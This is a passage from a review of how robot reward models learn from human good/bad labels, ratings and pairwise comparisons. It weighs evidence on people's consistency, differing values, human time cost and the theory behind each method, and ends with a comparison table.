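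This explanation supports the assumption that people err on close pairs, but another result seems to conflict with it. Agreement among the 50 people rose during training, from a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. If the pairs had simply become harder to tell apart, agreement should have fallen. Choosing pairs on which people agreed didn't reliably improve scores. In a test with first-round answers, the 100 pairs with the highest agreement led to lower scores than 100 random pairs for standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), and to a slightly higher score for running.

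Random mistakes can't explain much of the mismatch between the crowd's choices and the script's. If each of 50 people independently chose the clip with the higher return 60% of the time, the majority would still choose it about 90% of the time. Some of the mismatches are ties. The rest suggest that people were judging something other than the benchmark's formula, so a lower benchmark score doesn't always mean they failed to teach the robot what they wanted. In one example, though, the crowd had asked for walking and the robot ended up running, with both feet off the ground.

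A study of a robotics method called *Residual Reward Models* (2025) shows the same kind of disagreement on single pairs. Five volunteers compared clips with each clip's true return displayed above it, as a guide for doubtful cases. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these answers are errors that should disappear as the gap in return grows. But if people dislike clumsiness and the return doesn't account for it, the answers may persist even when the gap is large.

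### The same pair, judged twice

Nobody in Metcalf and colleagues' crowd judged the same pair twice, so the results mix each person's inconsistency with differences between people. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) did repeat pairs, in a study where 42 people compared videos of a simulated arm moving a can from one table to another. Each person judged 105 different pairs and, at intervals, 10 randomly chosen pairs they had already seen. The half who used a plain interface, with two videos side by side, gave the same answer on 79% of the repeats.

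| | Labels (Yu and colleagues) | Comparisons, plain interface (Lyu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What people watched | One 3-second movement | Two whole attempts of up to 8 seconds |
| People | 45 | 21 |
| Repeats per person | 100 | 10 |
| Possible answers | 2 | 3, counting ties |
| Answers that matched | 76% | 79% |

The two rates are almost the same, but differences between the studies could hide a real gap in either direction. Two differences count in favour of comparisons. With three possible answers, fewer matches happen by luck, and because all the attempts in Lyu and colleagues' study succeeded, many pairs were probably close and so harder to judge consistently. Two others count against them. Some pairs came up again while people could still remember their answers, and a whole attempt gives a person more to judge than a single movement does. A fairer test would have the same people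 label and compare the same clips, then do both again. No robotics study appears to have done this, so the common claim that people compare more consistently than they label remains untested in robotics.

The other half of Lyu and colleagues' participants used an interface with several aids. It marked moments such as collisions in the video, showed how unusual a clip was in some respect, began with pairs that differed clearly, and suggested a break after an inconsistent answer. When these participants saw a pair again, they gave the same answer 89% of the time. This improvement over the plain interface is more than three times the gap between labels and plain comparisons in the table, though the study can't show which aid made the difference. People with the plain interface were not significantly less confident in their answers, so asking people how sure they are may not reveal inconsistency.

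Interviews with 12 other people showed that standards can also shift during comparisons. One participant at first thought it essential that the robot not knock the can over, because he thought it probably couldn't pick the can up afterwards. After seeing the robot knock the can over and then pick it up, he cared less about collisions. His criteria changed even though he wasn't using a threshold for what counted as a good clip. Another participant missed a small collision between the can and the table.

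Consistency also depends on what people have to judge. For *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four people scored 200 samples of robot navigation twice, answering two questions in the same form. Their agreement with themselves was "almost perfect" on one question but generally lower on the other, where people could reasonably differ about how the robot should move to reach its goal efficiently.

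### Which differences between people comparisons remove

Comparisons remove differences in how strict people are, because the Bradley–Terry formula has no threshold. This would be an advantage with Yu and colleagues' workers, since the differences measured among them were in strictness.

Even if the formula holds, pairwise comparisons bring thresholds back when people can also call two clips equal or skip them. One person may call two clips equal when another still sees a winner. B-Pref's skipping teacher needs a minimum return below which a clip isn't worth judging, and people can differ on that minimum too.

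Comparisons don't remove differences in what people value. Suppose clip A earns 4 points for gentleness and 1 for speed, and clip B earns 1 and 4. Someone who counts gentleness double gives A a return of 9 and B a return of 6, so she prefers A with 95% probability. Someone who counts speed double prefers B with the same probability. If the system pools equal numbers of answers from both people, half the answers favor A, and the fitted model gives the two clips equal returns. The model would also give them equal returns if everyone found the clips indistinguishable.

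If 70% of the answers come from people who care more about gentleness, A wins 68% of the time. A model fitted to these answers represents them as a mild preference that everyone shares, although each person's preference is strong. The robot will then be gentle for everyone, including the people who want it to hurry. Pooled labels have the same problem, and they also keep the other difference between people, which comparisons remove.

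People often value different things, even in simple tasks. All 12 people whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed put either safety or efficiency first when judging how a robot moved a can. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) found with grocery checkout tasks that what people want also depends on the object the robot is carrying and its surroundings. But people sometimes disagree less. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023), five people compared clips of simulated robot hands, and most of their average preferences agreed. Each person saw a different random sample of clips, so the disagreements may not all reflect different tastes.

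Tests of pooling can miss differences in what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) used a simulated team of 100 annotators who varied in their random error, slips, short memory and readiness to declare a tie. All 100 worked from the same true reward, so the test shows whether a method can handle careless people, but not whether it can handle people who want different things.

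Grouping users, as PREC does, or asking about each quality separately, as in Freeform Preference Learning, can keep different values separate. Before using either, a designer needs to know whether two people disagree because they want different things or because one of them wasn't paying attention. Repeating questions helps distinguish these cases. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of social behaviour for robots, people choose suitable actions for a robot in 1,800 everyday scenes, 20 of which are repeated. The benchmark gives more weight to people who repeat their own choices, whether or not they agree with the majority. This protects a minority with steady preferences, but it also gives more weight to anyone who consistently picks the first action on the list.

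## How much data and human time each needs

Repeating questions shows which people answer consistently, but each repeat takes time they could have spent on a new clip. Whether labels or comparisons use that time better depends on what is counted. Papers often report only the number of answers, but the number of clips a person watches, the minutes spent answering and the time the robot spends moving matter too.

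### Answers, clips, minutes and robot time

The amount of data a method needs can be a poor guide to the human time it takes. For HIL-SERL, an operator holding down a button labels about 1,200 camera frames in around five minutes. In the Jenga task, 500 labels needed 500 attempts by the robot, so the robot's speed limited how fast labels could be collected. Christiano and colleagues found that shorter clips don't necessarily save time, because people need a while to understand what is happening in them.

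A person may also spend most of a session on things other than answering. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025), people trained simulated robots with two methods, using 40 comparisons per method for one task and 48 for another. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. At seven seconds per answer, 48 comparisons for each of the two methods would take about 11 minutes in total, so the rest of the session probably went on instructions and waiting for the robot to train.

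Human answers were already cheap in 2017. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari game cost about $25. A physical robot adds to the expense because it has to practice in real time, usually with someone supervising.

### Half an hour of labels against half an hour of comparisons

The user study by White and colleagues is the most direct test with real people. Twenty people who had never seen the simulated robots each spent 30 minutes labelling clips "good" or "bad" and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order with a ten-minute break in between. The clips lasted one to two seconds. Seven people trained Cheetah (a running robot), seven trained Swimmer, and six taught Hopper to do a backflip. The study fixed the time instead of the number of answers, so a quicker method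 could collect more answers.

People gave labels faster than comparisons, averaging 14.03 labels or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Over half an hour, that is about 420 labels or 260 comparisons. The comparisons still showed people more behaviour, because each one contains two clips, or about 520 clips in total. At these speeds, a comparison is the better use of a person's time only if it improves the reward model more than about 1.6 labels would.

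The gap was widest for Cheetah, where a comparison took more than twice as long as a label. White and colleagues attributed this mainly to pairs of very similar clips. The gap was smaller for Swimmer and Hopper, whose goals were somewhat harder to judge from one clip.

On Cheetah, labels and comparisons taught the robot about equally well on average. One person's labels produced a robot that finished with a reward below −10, while every other run with either method ended above zero, usually above 20. On Swimmer, labels did as well as comparisons or better. The benchmark has no reward for a backflip, so White and colleagues judged Hopper from videos. Both methods produced a backflip, and the researchers thought the best one learned from labels was closer to what they wanted.

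They also plotted results for only the three most successful people on Cheetah and Swimmer, because they thought some participants may have misunderstood the task. In these plots, labels consistently did better than preferences. But choosing people by their results favours a method with more variable results, since its best three runs can be better even if its average is not. The full groups are fairer evidence, and in them the two methods tied on one task and labels had at most a modest lead on the other.

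One of the researchers also tried both methods, and labels did better on both tasks for the same amount of time. The researcher did one run per method and task and knew what the study was testing.

In the questionnaires, people found comparisons more demanding and difficult than labels, and said comparing left them more insecure and discouraged. They also thought they had done the job better with labels. Yet they liked the two methods equally, and one participant preferred comparisons because they were more of a challenge.

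With six or seven people per task, one bad session can change the average. The participants had also watched sample videos of good and bad behaviour beforehand, which probably helped them settle on a threshold. After the half-hour of answers, each simulated robot trained for 4 million steps, which would take more than 110 hours at ten steps a second, the rate of Johannsmeier and Narang's arm.

White and colleagues also tested both methods with the same number of scripted answers, which meant that comparisons used twice as many clips. Ratings with two or three classes beat comparisons on a four-legged robot with 2,000 answers, and ratings with five or six classes beat them on a two-legged walker with 1,000. A binary label therefore isn't always worth as much as a comparison, even when neither contains mistakes.

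### Comparisons against exact scores

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They reported this as their experience and gave no measurements. They did test whether comparisons or scores train a better reward model, but a script supplied both without error.

In the scoring version, the script gave the true total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict it by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the simulated robots, with 700 answers and five runs per task. On the Atari games, with 5,500 answers and usually three runs, the two versions often performed differently, but neither was better on every game.

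Christiano and colleagues think the scale of the rewards explains why comparisons worked better than true totals on the robots, even though a total contains more information than a choice between two clips. Suppose clips from early in training earn about 5 and later ones about 300. A 10% error on a later clip adds 900 to the squared error, while mistaking an early clip worth 5 for one worth 0 adds only 25. Training therefore puts little weight on the differences between early clips. The Bradley–Terry loss depends on which clip is better and how far apart the model already scores them, so large totals do not dominate it.

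In the Atari games, the researchers limited every reward to a narrow range, so the model effectively had to predict only whether each reward was positive, zero or negative. This removed the problem of scale, and with it the advantage of comparisons.

The experiment is often relevant to arguments about scores, but it didn't test binary labels. Nobody judged whether a clip was good, there was no threshold, and the loss was a squared error. Good/bad labels use a logistic loss much like the one for comparisons, so they avoid the difficulty that hurt the scores. If anything, the Atari result suggests that coarse absolute answers can compete with comparisons, though the sign of a game's reward differs from a person's opinion of a clip.

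### Ten thousand simulated answers of each type

Ratings did better in a broader test that used scripted feedback. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 items of each of six types of feedback. Four were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two were judgments of groups of similar states and actions, either one group at a time or in pairs. They used this feedback to train policies for six simulated walking, running and swimming robots, one simulated arm and three driving tasks, with five datasets for each.

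The script divided the range of returns into ten equal bands and rated each 50-step clip from 1 to 10 according to its band. For comparisons, it left out pairs with nearly equal returns, so the comparison data excluded the questions people find hardest.

Without noise, ratings and comparisons both produced rewards that correlated strongly with the true reward on the walking, running and swimming robots. No type of feedback was best on every task, and other types matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. Judgements of groups of states usually led to the best policies, but they would be hard to collect because people would have to understand what each group had in common. A strong correlation with the true reward was a poor guide to how well the robot behaved. On Ant, the learned reward closely followed the true one, but the policy still performed well below the best.

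Metz and colleagues then added errors of comparable size to each type of feedback. They shifted ratings at random. For comparisons, they added noise to the underlying returns, so mistakes mostly affected pairs with similar returns. The correlation with the true reward fell clearly for both ratings and comparisons, but much less for judgements of groups of states.

Combining types of feedback gave mixed results. Metz and colleagues trained one reward model per type and averaged their outputs, and one version gave less weight to models with uncertain predictions. The combination matched the best single type on HalfCheetah, a running robot, but did no better than the average single type on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. Adding types of feedback may not help if the average includes a weak reward model.

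A ten-point rating can carry up to 3.3 bits and a binary label at most one, so these results may make ratings look better than binary labels would. It is also unrealistic to expect people to give this much feedback. Even at the pace of White and colleagues' participants, 10,000 two-class labels would take about 12 hours and 10,000 comparisons about 19.

Human ratings are less consistent than ratings simulated by a script with added noise. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the behaviour of a simulated robot arm. They differed in how many of the available classes they used, and often gave different ratings to attempts with similar returns. Policies trained on simulated ratings did slightly better than those trained on the human ones. Human comparisons also tend to be less useful than scripted ones. In most of Christiano and colleagues' Atari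 games, human answers worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of scripted answers, and often only as well as 40% fewer scripted answers.

### One score, many comparisons

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) claim in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* that their method needs less feedback than pairwise methods. A teacher scores each whole episode from 0 to 10. The system then compares every new score with all the old ones and fits the reward model to the resulting pairs, so 250 scores provide up to 31,125 comparisons. As with pairs built from binary labels, one mistaken score can make many comparisons wrong.

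Because people can't score hundreds of episodes accurately, the method puts less trust in pairs with similar scores. Instead of treating the higher-scored episode as better with certainty, it aims for a probability of

1 − 1 / (2(d + 2)²)

where d is the difference between the scores. A difference of 1 gives 94% and a difference of 8 gives 99.5%. When Liu and colleagues added random errors to scripted scores, this softening improved learning on both of the tasks they tried. With larger errors, it helped an arm press a button but no longer gave a simulated runner an advantage over treating the pairs as certain.

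The method matched or beat PEBBLE on two movement tasks and two manipulation tasks, although PEBBLE received more than three times as many answers. But each score covered an episode of about 300 steps, and each comparison covered two clips of 50 steps. A teacher therefore watches about three times as much behaviour for one score as for one comparison, and the two methods used roughly equal amounts of footage. The method needed fewer answers, but it may not save human time, which the experiments could not measure because scripts gave the answers.

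A few people also trained the simulated arm to press the button, using about 300 scores. While they judged a new episode, the interface showed them four earlier episodes with their scores, which they could revise. This is a sensible way to keep their standard from drifting, but it gives them more footage to watch and makes scoring partly comparative.

### How much technique changes the count

Papers on pairwise preferences have reported using from a few dozen to many thousands of human judgments. Much of this variation comes from the learning method and the task, so it is risky to compare the number of labels in one paper with the number of preferences in another.

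Metcalf and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons needed by also training the reward model on behaviour that nobody had judged. Part of the model learns features by predicting the next state from the current state and action, using everything the robot has done. A simple final layer then turns these features into a reward. Actions with similar consequences get similar features, so each comparison can inform the reward for more actions.

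They report that their method did as well with 50 comparisons as existing methods did with 500. The table shows the average return during training as a share of the return of a robot trained on the true reward. One version of their method learns the prediction by matching the predicted next state to the real one, and the other also learns to tell the real one from other states. A script gave all the answers, and each figure is an average of ten runs.

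| | PEBBLE, 500 comparisons | PEBBLE, 50 | Matching, 50 | Telling apart, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Four-legged walking | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Running | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

With 50 comparisons, only one version of the new method reached PEBBLE's level at 500, and on only one of the three tasks. In most cases, though, the new method did far better than PEBBLE with the same 50 comparisons. Manipulation needed many more comparisons. On button pressing, the version that tells states apart scored 0.49 with 2,500 comparisons, while PEBBLE scored 0.66 with 10,000. The matching version failed because it learned nearly the same representation for every state.

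This saving isn't specific to comparisons, since PREC learns its features for good/bad labels in a similar way.

An engineer's rough guess at the reward can also replace some of the human answers. In *Residual Reward Models*, the reward is the sum of a fixed guess, such as the negative distance from the gripper to the object, and a learned correction. The guess leads the robot towards the object from the start, so people soon have useful behaviour to compare, and the correction can override the guess where it is wrong. On a simulated window-opening task, with at most 400 human comparisons spread over the first 200,000 steps, this method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE.

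The rough guess also reduced the effect of wrong answers. On a button-pressing task where a script reversed one comparison in ten, a standard method succeeded 16% of the time, while the same method with a distance-based guess succeeded 99% of the time. When the script reversed 15% of answers, the success rates fell to 2% and 46%. This increase of five percentage points in errors lowered success more than many papers report from a large cut in the number of answers.

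The same study trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a real Franka arm. After 800,000 simulated steps, the arm picked up a block and carried it to a target in 95% of trials, while it never succeeded with PEBBLE. During training, a script supplied 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, about 8,000 in total. The trials show that the policy transfers to hardware, but they don't show that a person could teach it in a few hours.

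Muslimani and Taylor reduce the number of queries people need to answer by training the reward model on examples of bad behaviour before anyone answers a query. They record 50,000 steps of a robot acting at random and give every step the lowest possible reward. The robot also learns from these steps before the first query, so that people don't spend time judging similar random behaviour.

Adding this step to four comparison methods on nine simulated tasks significantly improved learning in 23 of the 36 combinations and significantly worsened it in none. When the step was used with scores instead of comparisons, the robot needed as few as 60 scores to end up performing about as well as one trained on the true reward. Scripts supplied all these comparisons and scores. In the study with 16 people, PEBBLE with the added step also beat plain PEBBLE on both tasks, in either speed of learning or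 final performance.

The method in effect gives a comparison-based system a large set of "bad" labels that no person had to provide. These labels supply some of the absolute information that comparisons leave out. They are only roughly right, since a random movement is occasionally useful, and someone has to know the lowest possible reward. Collecting them also takes robot time in place of human time. At ten steps a second, 50,000 steps take about 83 minutes, during which a real arm would be moving at random and might hit nearby objects.

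Evidence from real people remains limited. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on anyone but the researchers. Of those that had, only 41% included non-experts.

### What the theory assumes about mistakes

In theory, whether a comparison is more informative than a score or a label depends on the size of the errors in each. Suppose two clips have nearly the same return, and a person's comparisons of them follow the Bradley–Terry model. After n comparisons, the variance of the estimated gap in return is about 4/n. If the person instead scores each clip n/2 times, with a typical error of σ, the variance is 4σ²/n. Comparisons therefore give the better estimate only if σ is above 1. With 100 answers and a σ of 2, the typical error in the gap is 0.2 from comparisons and 0.4 from scores.

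Nihar Shah and colleagues (2014) studied this trade-off more generally in *When Is It Better to Compare than to Score?* Online workers in their experiments typically made comparisons faster than they gave scores, and each comparison contained less noise but also less information. In their analysis, comparisons are better when the reduction in noise makes up for the lost information. The workers were not judging robot videos. White and colleagues' participants were slower at comparing, but their alternative was a two-way label instead of a numerical score.

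A similar calculation works for binary labels. Suppose the person perceives each clip's return with a normally distributed error. She labels a clip good if its return seems above a fixed threshold, and in a comparison she chooses the clip whose return seems higher. When both returns are close to the threshold, one comparison gives as much information about the gap between them as labeling both clips, so the two methods are equally informative about the gap per clip watched. The labels also show where each clip lies relative to the threshold.

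At the speeds White and colleagues measured, 8.7 comparisons a minute would be worth 17.4 labels, about a quarter more than the 14.03 labels people gave in that time. This advantage disappears if watching two clips at once makes the person's errors just 11% larger. But if the person's threshold varies from clip to clip as much as their perception does, one comparison is worth four labels, and comparisons are about two and a half times as efficient. Both questions also become less informative when the answer is nearly certain. A designer choosing between them for efficiency would first need to measure how much the person's perception and threshold vary.

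Learning a policy adds the problem of credit assignment. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) proves that a robot can learn from a single "good" or "bad" label at the end of each episode. As the number of episodes grows, the algorithm's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the chance of "good" is a logistic function of a weighted sum of known features of the episode. It therefore applies only if the person's threshold for "good" stays stable and the features capture what the person cares about. It doesn't show that a few hundred labels are enough for a robot that sees through a camera.

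*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the form of comparisons, can use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with little extra data. This holds if the algorithm tolerates small errors in the reward and if a reward determines people's choices through a known formula such as Bradley–Terry. People compare new trajectories with a fixed reference trajectory. The share of comparisons that a new trajectory wins shows how far its return is above or below the reference's, and the algorithm can use that difference as the reward.

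Comparing every trajectory with one fixed trajectory is close to giving a binary label, with the fixed trajectory as the threshold. The person sees this threshold each time instead of having to remember it. But the calculation depends on her mistakes being independent, so that they average out over many answers, unlike the mistakes of B-Pref's teacher with a short memory. When no single reward can explain the preferences, for instance because they form a cycle, Wang and colleagues need a more demanding reduction, to a game between policies.

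### Counts from real people and from scripts

The table lists the data and human time that several methods used, and marks simulated answers. Times marked "Estimate" are calculated from the number of answers and the average answering speeds in White and colleagues' study, and exclude instructions and waiting. The tasks and standards of success differ, so a smaller count doesn't necessarily mean a method is more efficient.

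| Method | What one answer covers | Number of answers | Human time | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, success labels | One camera frame | About 1,200 | About 5 minutes, plus demonstrations and corrections | Real arms |
| VICE-RAQ, success labels | One camera image | 25 to 75, plus 80 images of success | 2 to 5 minutes for the queries (estimate) | Real arm |
| White and colleagues, good/bad labels | One clip of 1 to 2 seconds | About 420 | 30 minutes | Simulated robots |
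| White and colleagues, comparisons | Two clips of 1 to 2 seconds | About 260 | 30 minutes | Simulated robots |
| Christiano and colleagues, comparisons | Two clips of 1 to 2 seconds | 700 | 35 minutes to an hour | Simulated robots |
| PEBBLE, comparisons for a backflip | Two short clips | 50 | At most an hour | Simulated robot |
| *Residual Reward Models*, comparisons | Two short clips | 400 | 46 minutes (estimate) | Simulated arm |
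| Muslimani and Taylor, comparisons | Two short clips | 40 or 48 per method | Sessions of 1 to 1.5 hours | Simulated pendulum and cart-pole |
| Muslimani and Taylor, scores | One short clip | As few as 60 (simulated) | None | Simulated walking and running |
| Liu and colleagues, scores | One whole episode | About 300 | Not stated | Simulated arm |
| Metcalf and colleagues, comparisons | Two 50-step clips | 50 to 500 (simulated) | None; 6 to 57 minutes for a person (estimate) | Simulated walking and running |
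| Metcalf and colleagues, comparisons | Two 50-step clips | 2,500 to 10,000 (simulated) | None; 5 to 19 hours for a person (estimate) | Simulated arm |
| Metz and colleagues, ratings from 1 to 10 | One 50-step clip | 10,000 (simulated) | None; at least 12 hours for a person (estimate) | Simulated robots and driving |
| Metz and colleagues, comparisons | Two 50-step clips | 10,000 (simulated) | None; 19 hours for a person (estimate) | Simulated robots and driving |
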